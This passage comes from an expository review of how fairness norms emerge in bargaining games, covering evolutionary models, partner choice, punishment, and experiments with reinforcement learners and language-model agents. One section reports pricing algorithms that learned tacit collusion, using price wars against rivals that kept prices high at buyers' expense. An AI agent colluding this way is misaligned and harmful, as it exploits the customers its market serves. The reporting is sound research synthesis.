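Information about responders removes this weakness. If proposers sometimes discover that a responder is soft, they offer less, so soft players earn less than fair ones even when nobody is greedy. Nowak and colleagues model this as a drop, a, in the average offer that high-offering proposers make to responders who would accept less. Any drop above zero gives fair players the advantage over soft ones.

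Greedy players can still win if they start out common enough. In a population of only fair and greedy players, the fair ones take over if their share exceeds h − a, where h is the high offer and a is the average drop. With a high offer of $40 and an average drop of $10, fair players need more than 30 percent of the population. Because h is below half, they never need a majority, and Nowak and colleagues show that they will displace greedy players in the long run if random mutations keep disturbing the population.

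The full model allowed any offer and any minimum acceptable offer. In each generation, 100 players played about 50 rounds in each role. A proposer offered its own usual amount or the lowest offer it knew the responder had accepted, whichever was smaller, and occasionally tried offering slightly less. A fraction w of the population learned of each accepted offer. When w was zero, offers and minimums fell close to zero. As w rose, both approached half, with minimums slightly below offers. Playing more rounds also made the outcome fairer.

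A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows how scarce the information can be. Suppose proposers normally offer m, and a responder with R rounds left in that role gets a lower offer, l. Accepting brings l now but reduces later offers from every proposer who hears about it, at an expected cost of wR(m − l). Refusing is therefore at least as good when:

w ≥ l / [R(m − l)]

With 50 rounds left and a usual offer of $40, a responder should refuse $10 if at least 1 percent of proposers will hear about it, and $30 if at least 6 percent will. With five rounds left, those thresholds rise to about 7 and 60 percent. Very low offers are therefore worth refusing even if few proposers will hear about it, but slightly unfair ones are worth refusing only if many more will, especially when few rounds remain.

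### Why reputation need not lead to half

Nowak and colleagues did not allow a player's offer and minimum to add up to more than the whole sum. With $100 to divide, a player who offered $40 could not insist on more than $60. They reasoned that nobody would demand less for themselves as proposer than as responder. In a note, they acknowledge that without this restriction, high levels of information would lead proposers to offer almost everything. In *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners*, Debove, Baumard and André object that offers settle at half only because of this arbitrary assumption.

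The objection is sound, because perfect information reverses the players' positions. A proposer who knows that the responder will refuse anything below $90 must choose between $10 and nothing, which is the choice a responder normally faces.

Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, rebuilt the model without the restriction. The proposer knows the lowest offer the responder will accept with a fixed probability. Each player has three traits that evolve: the lowest offer it will accept, the offer it makes when uninformed, and the highest demand it will meet when informed.

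When proposers never know the minimum a responder will accept, offers and minimums stay low. As the probability that proposers know it rises, responders gain more from having a high minimum, so minimums go up. Even a modest probability can lead uninformed proposers to raise their offers too, because they meet more responders who will refuse a low one. When proposers always know the minimum, responders end up with the large share that proposers take in the ordinary game.

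An equal split has no special status in this model; it is one point between the two extremes that a particular level of information happens to produce. Akdeniz and van Veelen expect that real offers would not exceed half, because the rules of the game make commitment easier for proposers than for responders, but their model does not include this difference. Reputation is a much better explanation of why responders can benefit from refusing offers than of why people divide equally.

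### Evidence from people's minimums

Akdeniz and van Veelen also used human data to test whether noise alone keeps offers up. In the models of Gale and colleagues and of Rand and colleagues, a responder never benefits from refusing. Lower minimum acceptable offers therefore always do better, so zero should be the most common minimum and each higher value should be rarer than the last. In eight pooled experiments, however, more people had minimums between 25 and 50 percent of the sum than below 25 percent. Akdeniz and van Veelen conclude that any successful explanation must include some way for responders to benefit from refusing.

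They also found that much of the fairness in the noise models came from the assumption that a mutant could choose any offer or minimum. When mutants differed only slightly from their parents, offers and minimums were significantly lower. This weakens the earlier suggestion that ordinary errors could keep offers between strangers at around a fifth of the sum.

The human pattern is not universal. The minimums on Yasawa, and those of most of the language models that Li and Shirado tested, are closer to what the noise models predict.

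Reputation cannot directly explain why people refuse offers in laboratory games, because experimenters exclude it. Akdeniz and van Veelen therefore describe the mechanism as commitment. Each refusal costs money, but a disposition to refuse can bring better offers if others can recognise it. They may not need a record of past deals to do so. Akdeniz and van Veelen cite an experiment in which people used facial cues to predict, with some success, who would reject an offer. On this account, people refuse even in anonymous games because they are acting on a disposition that brings better offers elsewhere.

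### Freedom to leave

In a market, a responder that refuses an offer can look for another proposer, and what it can expect to get elsewhere is its *outside option*. No proposer can profitably offer less than this, because the responder would leave.

Suppose agents meet at random and chance decides who proposes the split. Over many deals, each agent proposes half the time, so its average share is half. If waiting for the next deal reduces its value to a fraction δ, a responder should refuse anything below δ/2, and a proposer has no reason to offer more. If waiting reduces the value by 10 percent, δ is 0.9 and the offer is $45 out of $100; if it reduces the value by half, the offer is $25. Jean-Baptiste André and Nicolas Baumard showed in 2011 how such outside options can lead to equal division.

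Bargaining power does not usually depend on chance, so Debove and colleagues had strong agents propose the division whenever they met weak ones. Agents who agreed on a division left the pool of available partners for a while, and those who failed to agree went straight back to it. Agents in this model lose little by changing partners when new partners turn up quickly and deals last a long time. When the rate of meeting partners was 100 times the rate at which deals ended, strong agents came to offer weak ones nearly half. When the meeting rate was a hundredth of the rate at which deals ended, they offered very little. Near-even splits persisted when only 5 percent of agents were weak, and in populations as small as 50.

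Weak agents do well here because they sometimes meet each other. A simplified version of the argument makes this clear. Suppose half the population is weak, and let G be a weak agent's average share per deal. A strong agent offers it δG, just enough to stop it from leaving. With another weak agent, it proposes half the time and averages half the sum. So:

G = ½ × δG + ½ × ½

Solving this shows that the strong player offers the weak player a share of δ/(4 − 2δ). The offer is $49 when waiting reduces the payoff's value by 1 percent, $41 when it reduces it by 10 percent, and $17 when it reduces it by half.

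The equation also shows when freedom to leave is worthless. An agent that always responds and never proposes has only the first kind of meeting, so G = δG, which is true only if G is zero. For example, a hospital gains nothing by leaving a supplier if every supplier makes take-it-or-leave-it offers and the hospital learns the terms only on meeting them, because the next one will offer just as little. Debove and colleagues add that equality would not evolve if strong agents could stop weak ones from dealing with each other. An exclusive contract might have that effect between purchasing agents.

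*Partner choice creates fairness in humans* (2015) combined a human experiment with simulations and a mathematical model, and found that partner choice leads to fairness only when individuals have equal outside options. This is consistent with the result for strong and weak agents. As changing partners becomes easier, both kinds of agent come to expect about half from their next deal, so their outside options become equal even though they still differ in strength.

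### Partners who bring different things

The two hospitals may not contribute equally to the $100 saving on gloves. If one orders nine times as many as the other, it might reasonably ask for more than half the saving. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, modelled agents who produce something together and choose partners by how they propose to divide it. The most successful agents divided it in proportion to each agent's contribution. Partner choice therefore favours even splits between equal contributors, but it could also lead to a fair 90–10 split between these two hospitals.

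Choice may also increase existing inequality, because people with more to offer are more attractive partners. Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023), in *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, tested this with 336 people in groups of eight. They gave participants high or low endowments and made some people's contributions more productive than others'. They found that choosing partners could widen the gaps in resources between participants.

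A partner's fairness can still make up for a lack of wealth. In *Exploring the trade-off between quality and fairness in human partner choice*, Raihani and Barclay (2016) used a version of the dictator game in which people chose between partners who differed in wealth and fairness. Most people preferred the richer of two equally fair partners, but they preferred a poor, fair partner to a rich, stingy one, especially when wealth was likely to change. If others choose this way, a rich trader has a reason to share that goes beyond the immediate deal.

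### Learners that choose their partners

The models so far assume that agents respond sensibly to reputations or to better opportunities elsewhere. Simple learners have to discover these responses. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) used the prisoner's dilemma to examine whether they could. Two cooperators earned 3 each, and two defectors earned 1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator earned 0.

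The agents used Q-learning, with small neural networks in place of tables and a discount factor of 0.99. Their only rewards were their own payoffs. In each round, every agent saw what each of the others had done most recently and chose one to play with. The chosen agent could not refuse.

At first, nearly all agents learned to defect. By about 2,500 training episodes, they had become better at finding partners who had cooperated, and mostly exploited them. But cooperators attracted more partners and so had more chances to earn, and agents gradually learned to defect against those who had defected. Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome after about 10,000 episodes and predominated after about 15,000. By then, many agents were playing *tit-for-tat*, which means copying the partner's last action. When the researchers paired agents at random instead, the agents quickly learned to defect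 and kept defecting.

This comparison with random matching, a kind that Zheng and colleagues did not report for the ultimatum game, shows that the structure of exchange can determine whether payoff-seeking learners cooperate. Anastassacos and colleagues also report that two agents who played only each other learned to defect every time, so in this setting cooperation emerged when agents could choose partners but not when they simply kept the same one. But the agents chose only between cooperating and defecting, and agents that cooperate to produce a gain might still divide it unequally.

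The simulation also showed that punishing defectors could hurt the punisher. The visible record showed one action without context, so an agent that had defected against a defector looked like any other defector, and fewer agents chose it in the next round. Agents that always cooperated avoided this penalty and earned the most in the middle of training. They benefited from tit-for-tat agents, which punished defectors and lost partners for it.

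### How others judge a refusal

A reputation system can avoid penalising such agents if it takes into account whom they refused to help. Smit and Santos (2024) compared rules for doing this in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*. *Indirect reciprocity* means that agents help those with good reputations, rather than those who have helped them personally. In the game, a donor decides whether to give up some of its own payoff to give someone else a larger benefit, and everyone then learns the donor's new reputation. The table shows four well-known rules.

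| Rule | Helped a good agent | Helped a bad agent | Refused a good agent | Refused a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Good | Bad | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | Bad | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Image scoring has the same flaw as the record in the partner-selection study, because it is based only on an agent's actions. Under simple standing and stern judging, an agent can refuse a bad partner without losing its good reputation.

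Smit and Santos divided the population into a majority and a minority group and allowed different rules for interactions within and between groups, which gave 256 combinations. They first calculated which combinations could sustain cooperation in theory. They then simulated 50 Q-learners, 45 in the majority and 5 in the minority, for 250,000 interactions, and repeated each simulation 50 times. When a learner received help, it credited that help to its own most recent decision as a donor, so it could learn that helping others led to being helped, but only if others' reactions to its reputation made that true.

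In the theoretical analysis, the combinations that did best on both cooperation and fairness used simple standing or stern judging within groups and one of the same two rules between groups. Image scoring within groups caused cooperation to break down. A majority could cooperate without the minority, but the minority could not sustain cooperation even among its own members if the majority never helped anyone.

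Some rules that should have worked in theory did not reliably lead the learners to fair cooperation, even when the benefit of help was ten times its cost. Results under stern judging and its close variants came closest to the theory's predictions. When help was less valuable, even stern judging's success depended on how many agents started out with cooperative habits. A rule that can keep a fair arrangement stable therefore may not lead learners to it.

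"Fairness" in this study means the average payoff of the worse-off group divided by that of the better-off group. Some rules that ignored group membership produced little cooperation but still scored well, because the groups did equally badly. The measure can detect discrimination between groups, but it does not show how two partners divide a gain.

The comparison of rules still suggests that bargaining agents can develop the reputation Nowak and colleagues describe only if their records show the amounts they were offered. Suppose a market for purchasing agents publishes only the percentage of offers that each agent accepts. An agent that refuses $10 will look just as difficult as one that refuses $50, and proposers may avoid both.

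### Competition on one side of the market

A 1991 study by Alvin Roth and three colleagues reported the four-country ultimatum experiments that Roth and Erev set out to explain. The most common demands in those experiments stayed fairly close to half. The researchers also ran a small market in which several proposers, usually nine, made offers to one responder, who could accept or reject the highest. In all four countries, the responder was getting almost everything within a few rounds.

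Such one-sided results are common in competitive market experiments. *Gift Exchange and Reciprocity* (1998) notes that these markets usually reach the competitive price within a few periods, even if one side takes all the gains and the result is unfair by almost any definition.

It is tempting to infer that competition makes people selfish. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt showed in 1999 that people who dislike inequality would behave in the same way. In their formula, the value of an outcome to person i, in a group of n people, is:

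Uᵢ = xᵢ − [α/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − [β/(n − 1)] × Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here xᵢ is the person's own money, and each sum runs over everyone else in the group. The parameter α measures how much the person dislikes having less than others, and β how much they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and is less than 1.

In the two-person ultimatum game, a responder who accepts a share s below half gets s but falls behind the proposer by 1 − 2s. Refusing leaves both with nothing, which has a value of zero. The responder therefore accepts if s − α(1 − 2s) is at least zero, or:

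s ≥ α/(1 + 2α)

With α at 1, the threshold is one third, so this responder would refuse $30 out of $100 and accept $34. A proposer whose β is above 0.5 prefers an equal split even when the responder cannot refuse. One with a lower β offers only as much as seems necessary to avoid refusal.

Now suppose nine proposers compete for one responder, all with α = 1 and β = 0.5, and the highest offer is $80. Another proposer does better by outbidding that offer than by letting it stand. If it lets the offer stand, it gets nothing while the winner and the responder share $100, an outcome worth −100/9, or about −11, to it. If it offers a cent more, it keeps about $20, which puts it $60 behind the responder and $20 ahead of each of the eight other proposers. That outcome is worth 20 − 60/9 − 0.5 × 160/9, or about 4.

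The same comparison for any leading offer s of at least half gives a gain of:

(1 − s) × [1 + 2α/(n − 1) − β(n − 2)/(n − 1)]

This is positive whenever s is less than the whole sum, since β is less than 1. Outbidding is also better when the leading offer is below half. A proposer who holds back cannot make the outcome more equal, because another proposer will get the deal. The bidding therefore continues until the responder has nearly everything, however much the proposers dislike inequality.

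Competition among responders favours the proposer, but for a slightly different reason. Suppose one proposer offers $10 out of $100 to two responders with the same α and β, and a coin toss decides who gets the deal if both accept. Alone, either responder would refuse. But if the other is going to accept, refusing leaves a responder with nothing while the other two share $100, an outcome worth −50 to it. Accepting and winning the toss is worth −32.5. The responder therefore accepts a deal it dislikes, because refusing would no longer prevent the unequal split.

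If both responders refuse, though, the value to each is zero, and neither gains by giving in. Two such responders could hold out for a better offer if each trusted the other to do the same. A single competitor who cares only about money would break that arrangement. Proposers in the larger market cannot hold their offers down in the same way, because each gains by outbidding the rest.

Selfish proposers would also bid almost everything, so the final price in such a market is weak evidence of whether the traders care about fairness. Near-even offers in the ultimatum game are better evidence of what people want or expect, because competition does not force those offers.

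### Prices among agents that learn to barter

When agents exchange goods instead of dividing a sum of money, the price determines how they share the gain. In *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Johanson, Hughes and colleagues (2022) created Fruit Market, a simulated world where agents could move around, produce fruit, offer exchanges and eat. The agents differed in what they could produce and what they preferred. They started with no information about what their actions did or about other agents having their own goals.

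Through trial and error, the agents learned to produce goods and trade them for ones they preferred. When the researchers changed supply or demand, production, consumption and prices mostly moved in the directions that introductory economics predicts. In worlds with different regions, goods were cheaper where they were abundant. Some agents learned to act as merchants, without being programmed to, by buying goods in one region and carrying them to another where they sold for more.

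Johanson and colleagues found that whether agents learned to trade depended on details such as the rewards, the available bartering actions, the design of the agents and whether they could eat the goods they traded. Once trade was established, prices followed local supply without any rule about what was fair.

A stable price among such agents could easily be mistaken for a fairness norm. Suppose two kinds of fruit are equally plentiful and agents regularly exchange them one for one. If the harvest of one kind doubles and the rate soon moves to two for one, scarcity explains both rates. Agents with a norm of trading one for one would turn down the new rate, even when accepting it would leave them better off than not trading, and others might avoid anyone who demanded it. The barter experiments show how learners respond to incentives, but an equal exchange rate in these experiments is not evidence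 that the learners have learned to treat each other fairly.

### Even splits need equal alternatives

Reputation and choice of partner can support fair division even without a lasting partner, but only under fairly narrow conditions. Freedom to leave produces even splits when traders contribute similar amounts, can change partners easily and can each expect about half elsewhere. If buyers greatly outnumber sellers, this freedom helps mainly the sellers. Public knowledge of past refusals protects responders from very low offers, but it can also raise their share above half if proposers know exactly what they will accept.

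Adding participants could therefore have opposite effects for the purchasing agents. When ten similar hospitals can all pool orders with one another, every agent has good alternatives. But if nine small hospitals must compete to join the order of one large hospital, the large one can take nearly all the saving, even if every agent dislikes inequality.

This distinction also matters for the claim that markets teach fairness. A farmer who trades with many neighbours on similar terms can leave a bad deal as easily as they can, but a farmer who can sell only to one visiting merchant cannot. If people learn what to expect from the deals they make, only the first farmer has reason to regard an even split as normal. A better test of the claim would therefore record how many partners each side can choose from, as well as how much food people buy.

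## When learning agents come to punish unfairness

A small hospital that can pool orders only with one large partner has no better deal available. It can still refuse a bad offer, and if the market's rules allow it, other agents can fine the large hospital for making one. Both responses cost money. Refusing may bring the small hospital better offers later, from the same partner or from others who hear about it. An onlooker who pays to fine the large hospital mainly helps whoever deals with that hospital next, so an agent that cares only about its own earnings should leave the fining to others.

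### Who pays for the fine

Suppose each fine takes $30 from the divider, as in the third-party punishment game of Henrich and colleagues. A divider who keeps all $100 and is fined once still has $70, more than the $50 from an even split. Two observers would have to pay to fine the divider before sharing became the better choice, and neither would get anything in return. With one observer per divider, and two-thirds of observers willing to pay, the expected fine is $20, too little to deter anyone who cares only about money.

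An agent that benefits from other agents' punishment of unfairness without contributing to it is a *second-order free rider*. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) describes the usual remedy, a *metanorm*, under which agents also punish those who fail to punish. But agents can then leave this additional punishment to others, which creates the same problem again. A group can avoid this endless series of punishments by collecting money for fines in advance, because it can then identify those who haven't contributed before anyone breaks a rule. This works only if the agents can agree on who should hold the money.

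Second-order free riders are easy to overlook because they behave well in every other way. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, give the example of agents that help everyone in a group where the norm is to help only those who have helped others. These agents lose nothing by doing so until selfish agents return, and the same is true of the players in Nowak and colleagues' model who would have accepted low offers.

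### Price wars between algorithms

Two lasting rivals can avoid this problem, because an agent that punishes the other also collects much of the benefit. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning agents set prices for competing sellers. The agents kept the same rivals throughout and could base their prices on past ones. They were not told to cooperate and could not communicate. In most runs, prices settled somewhat below the monopoly price and well above the competitive level. When an agent cut its price, it set off a temporary price war, after which prices gradually returned to their earlier level.

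High prices alone do not show that agents have learned to punish. In 2008, Waltman and Kaymak found that Q-learners restricted their output, which raises prices. The effect was even larger among agents that had no memory and gave no weight to the future, and these agents could not have been punishing a rival for what it did earlier. They had probably failed to learn the most profitable strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore examined both the prices their agents reached and how the agents reacted to a price cut.

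This kind of punishment may also cost a seller little, because answering a rival's price cut with its own wins back some customers. Collusion weakened as the number of sellers grew, but remained substantial with three or four. The free-rider problem could explain this, but so could the greater temptation to undercut when there are more rivals. The agents needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle down. At one decision a day, even 100,000 rounds would take more than 270 years, though prices began to rise much earlier.

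Anagnou and Salge count the result as a norm because prices differed across 1,000 runs with identical settings and depended on each run's history. The norm harmed buyers, because the sellers' agents were punishing one another for offering buyers a better deal. Buyers in the simulation are only a formula for how much each seller sells at given prices, so they cannot retaliate. Agents that sell gloves to hospitals could learn the same habit, and their price wars would look like enforcing fair dealing to anyone who watched only the sellers.

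### Learners with a reward for punishing

An agent has no such direct interest in punishing a stranger who has wronged somebody else. Three studies of neural-network learners, from 2020 to 2023, gave the agents an artificial incentive to do so and looked at what they learned from it.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) put groups of eight learners in a simulated world where they gathered berries worth 4 points each. One of the 24 kinds of berry was poisonous. The poison had no effect for 100 steps, after which every further berry was worth only 1 point to the agent that had eaten it. On their own, the agents never learned to avoid the poisonous kind.

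In other runs, an agent that ate the poisonous berry changed colour, which marked it for all the others to see. Any agent could fire a beam, losing 20 points itself and taking 35 from any agent it hit. Hitting a marked agent also earned the shooter 35 points, for a net gain of 15. The researchers had therefore supplied both the rule and the motive to enforce it, but the agents still had to learn how to aim, whom to hit and how to avoid becoming a target. They first stopped hitting unmarked agents, then got better at hitting marked ones, and finally began to eat fewer forbidden berries.

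A third set of runs added a "silly rule" that marked agents for eating a particular harmless berry. Agents under both rules ate fewer poisonous berries than those under the useful rule alone, and earned more in total midway through training. Some populations with only the useful rule relapsed into hitting unmarked agents, while those with both rules stayed accurate. Köster and colleagues suggest that the extra violations gave agents more practice at punishing. The earnings advantage disappeared later in training. One likely reason is that every correct hit, including those for eating a harmless berry, still lowered the group's total by 20 points, and every mistaken hit lowered it by 55.

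The agents had no reason to treat the two rules differently. An agent gains 4 points for eating a berry and loses 35 for being hit, so it does better to leave a forbidden berry alone if the chance of being hit is above about 11 percent, even if the berry is harmless.

In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), the agents themselves determine what counts as an offence. In one of the paper's two games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster when it fills more of the field, so everyone gains if they all plant the same one. Half of the agents prefer red and half prefer green, but all would rather eat than plant. Each agent shows the colour it last planted, or turns grey after it eats, and agents can zap one another with a punishing beam.

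Every agent saw a public record of who had zapped whom and in what circumstances, and used it to train part of its network to predict what the group would disapprove of. Each agent had a built-in bonus for zapping when it predicted disapproval, and a penalty, usually twice as large, for zapping otherwise. The agents thus started with a motive to punish as the group did but had to learn which behaviour the group punished.

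Compared with ordinary learners, these agents agreed on a single colour more often and earned more in total, even after subtracting the harm from punishment. They used the beam about as often as ordinary learners, so they must have used it differently. In their second game, where agents had to agree on which kind of pollution to clean up, Vinitsky and colleagues also tested agents that learned only from zaps they saw themselves. These agents still did better than ordinary learners, but by less.

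Some populations settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred. If many agents happened to plant blue early on and zapped those who did not, the others learned to expect disapproval for planting anything else, and the bonus gave them a reason to join in. Agents also zapped one another to compete for berries, so a norm could arise from attacks unrelated to enforcing a rule.

Dasgupta and Musolesi tested how large the built-in reward for punishing defectors has to be by comparing two amounts. Their five learners played the prisoner's dilemma in episodes of ten rounds. After each round, they could punish their own partner (direct punishment), a player in another game (third-party punishment) or both, depending on the version. The punisher lost 10 units, while the target lost only 3.

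When the payment for punishing a defector was 7, punishing meant a net loss of 3, and no population learned to punish or cooperate. When the payment was 12, punishing brought a net gain of 2, and every population came to cooperate. Reputation did not make up for the loss with the lower payment, even though punishing a defector raised an agent's public score by two points, twice as much as cooperating did, and agents in some populations used these scores to choose partners. Delay may have been part of the reason, because agents chose partners only once every ten rounds, and with a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten rounds away counts for about 35 percent of its value.

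When punishment was worthwhile, third-party punishment produced more cooperation than direct punishment, and the two together produced the most. But populations with only direct punishment had the highest total earnings, because their agents learned to punish only defectors and had few left to punish. Agents that could punish third parties never entirely stopped punishing cooperators, which reduced the group's total earnings by 13 units each time. Populations with both kinds of punishment earned the least.

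These three studies examine cooperation and obedience to rules, not how agents divide a gain. But they reveal a difficulty that any enforced norm is likely to face. When punishment works, offences become rare, and agents get less practice at recognising and punishing them. Partway through training, Vinitsky and colleagues had to stop their agents from updating their predictions, because otherwise earnings rose quickly and then fell. They suggest that the networks may have forgotten how to judge behaviour that no longer occurred. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's populations with direct punishment and no choice of partner, free riding kept returning until punishment increased again. Köster and colleagues' silly rule may have helped by giving agents more practice at enforcement.

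### Groups of language models

Language models already have some tendency to punish. When Li and Shirado tested models individually, the models fined unfair dividers. Whether a group of models can use punishment to maintain a norm is a separate question.

Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents, all running the same model, play a *donor game* in which no two agents met twice. Each agent began with 10 units. In every round, a donor saw how its recipient had behaved before and could then give it some units, and the recipient received double that amount. The prompt told agents to finish with as many units as possible. After 12 rounds, the richest half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This continued for ten generations.

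Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned far more than groups of Gemini 1.5 Flash agents, which earned more than groups of GPT-4o agents. When agents could also pay to punish others, the Claude groups earned still more, but the other two did not benefit. Over the generations, Claude's strategies became more elaborate and began to depend on how a recipient's own earlier recipients had treated others, much like the more successful reputation rules in the study by Smit and Santos. GPT-4o's strategies became more distrustful.

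The prompt did not tell the agents to enforce anything, so this is better evidence of punishment arising among agents than the studies with a built-in bonus. However, results varied widely between runs of the same model. Survival also depended on an agent's rank, so an agent could sometimes gain by making a rival poorer, whether or not that rival had been selfish.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had agents play a 15-round public goods game in groups of seven. Each agent received 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied the common pot by 1.6 before sharing it out. Agents could join an institution that allowed sanctions or one that did not. Where sanctions were allowed, an agent could spend a token from a second allowance of 20 to give another agent one token or take away three. Names changed every round, so no agent could build a reputation.

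Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each token spent on punishment destroys four in total. Without punishment, average earnings would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 times the average contribution. The last column of the table gives the difference between that figure and what the agents actually earned.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices of the group with sanctions | Punishment relative to reward | Tokens lost to punishment, per agent and round |
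|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, in a 2006 experiment | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.2 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 10.6 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 3.4 |

People punished more than they rewarded. Three of the ordinary models contributed well but punished very little relative to how much they rewarded, so the threat of punishment probably did little to keep up their contributions. Most reasoning models punished more, relative to how much they rewarded, and contributed less. The o3-mini agents at the high reasoning setting earned 37 tokens a round on average, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

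Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested this more directly by running the same public goods game with and without punishment. The same four agents played together for ten rounds. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every agent, and in the version with punishment, an agent could pay one token to take three from another.

Punishment should work well under these rules. An agent that withholds all 20 tokens gains 12. Four punishment points cancel that gain and cost the punisher 4 tokens. If the offender then contributes everything in the next round, each of the others gains 8. Even a lone punisher would end up 4 tokens ahead, although it would gain more if another agent paid for the punishment.

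People in the original experiments responded much as this calculation suggests. Their final contributions were 15.2 tokens with punishment and 3.0 without. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the option to punish lowered final contributions in all six, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The agents had less need of punishment, since they still contributed 8 to 16 tokens in the last round without it, but that does not explain why the option to punish lowered their contributions.

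Misdirected punishment may explain part of the fall in contributions. In three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. People sometimes punish generous contributors too, often in revenge for earlier punishment, but these agents showed almost no sign of retaliating, and in two of the three sizes the pattern was already present in the first round. The largest model punished low contributors more, as people usually do, but its contributions still fell by half a token. Teo regards the results on who was punished as tentative because they changed with model size and prompt wording. The program that read the agents' answers recorded any reply it could not interpret as no punishment, so the true amount was probably higher.

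All of these models are now old, and Qwen 2.5 is also small. Still, the experiments give reason not to assume that an agent that fines an unfair divider in a single prompt will enforce fairness in a group. Anyone running a market for purchasing agents would need to check whom the agents fine and whether the offenders then change their behaviour.

### People who deal with AI traders

People could also enforce fairness, if they refuse unfair offers from machines as readily as they refuse them from one another. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* suggests that they might. It asked 1,505 people in the United States how appropriate it would be to reject each possible split in the ultimatum game. They considered it about equally appropriate to reject a low offer from a language model and from a person. So although people disapproved more of low offers from models in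 the dictator game, they do not seem to think the owner deserves more punishment.

Participants considered it more appropriate to reject a generous offer when it came from a model. They may have objected because a model's offer of $80 out of its owner's $100 is unfair to the owner. They also thought it no less appropriate for a model to reject offers on someone's behalf than for the person to do so. A hospital that lets a software agent turn down a $10 offer would therefore not be breaking an accepted rule.

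People's judgments of what is appropriate may differ from what they do with their own money. The study cites two experiments from 2025 in which people demanded more from an AI proposer or rejected its low offers more often. It also cites one from 2003 in which low offers from a computer upset people less than those from a person. The results may differ because the 2003 computer was a simple program, while people now expect an AI system to act for somebody who benefits from the offer.

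*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) simulates a mixed population of people and artificial agents. The simulated people play one-shot ultimatum games and copy those who earn more. Without artificial agents, offers and minimum acceptable offers fall to zero. In the mixed population, about a tenth of each person's games are with artificial agents. These agents are more likely to accept higher offers, and when they propose, they estimate the lowest offer a person would accept and offer that amount.

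A person in this model benefits from a higher minimum because the machines respond by offering more. This is the same reputation mechanism, with a machine's estimate in place of a public record. The population could end up in one of three states. In the first, people become fair to everyone. In the second, they remain selfish, as they were without machines. In the third, they make fair offers to machines and accept the machines' offers, but reject other people's offers because their minimums have risen above what people are willing to give.

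All three outcomes were common, and people's initial behavior determined which one occurred. The third outcome disappeared if the machines were demanding enough, for example if they rejected even splits about half the time. The model assumes that machines will give up money indefinitely to make people fairer. A company might pay for that, but an agent that learned from its own earnings would face the same pressure to accept low offers as any other responder.

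### What punishment ends up enforcing

Without a special reward, punishment lasted mainly where punishers could expect to recover what they lost by punishing. Pricing agents repeatedly met the same few rivals, and people in the public goods experiments stayed in the same small group. As a market grows and partners change more often, more of the benefit of punishing goes to others. Henrich and colleagues found more punishment in larger communities, so people there must have some motive other than their own gain from future deals. The learners in Dasgupta and Musolesi's study had no such motive and stopped punishing as soon as it meant a small loss.

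The organiser of a market for purchasing agents could give them a motive to punish by paying them to report or fine greedy proposers, but this carries risks. In the berry world of Köster and colleagues, catching an offender earned almost as much as eating four berries, so an agent good at catching offenders would be worse off if everybody obeyed the rule. Agents would also be paid to enforce the official definition of an offence, whatever that definition is.

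Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour. An agent will follow a rule, whether or not it is fair, if the expected fine is larger than what the agent would gain by breaking it. An uneven split may even be easier to enforce than an equal one. A divider who could keep $100 gives up $30 under a 70–30 norm and $50 under an equal split, so a guaranteed fine of just over $30 is enough to maintain the first norm but not the second. Observers who punish only weakly may therefore end up supporting an uneven division, even if all of them would prefer an equal one.

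The effect of punishment also depends on who can punish. In the pricing simulations, only sellers could, and they used price wars to keep money from buyers. In the ultimatum game, the responder can refuse an offer, which gives the weaker side some protection. If large hospitals could fine small ones for turning down their offers, and the small ones could not fine them back, punishment would help the large hospitals keep most of the saving.

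## Whether norms learned under one structure carry over to another

Suppose a small hospital's purchasing agent has pooled orders with the same partner for a year, and both agents have learned to split the saving evenly. The hospital's agent now meets an agent it will never meet again. Nobody can respond later to a greedy offer, so it no longer has a selfish reason to avoid making one. If it still offers half, it shows *carry-over*, meaning that it continues a behaviour it learned under a different interaction structure.

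Much of the dispute about fairness is over how far norms learned under one structure carry over to another. A market's organiser needs to think only about the current rules if behaviour just tracks present incentives. But if fair dealing becomes a habit, two agents under the same rules may act differently because they learned to trade in different places. All three views of fairness rely on carry-over. On the first view, people bring a rule they learned in trade into an anonymous game where nothing enforces it. The second view can explain offers to strangers only if habits outlast the relationships that made them profitable. On the third, a language model picks up fairness from text whose writers learned it in their own lives.

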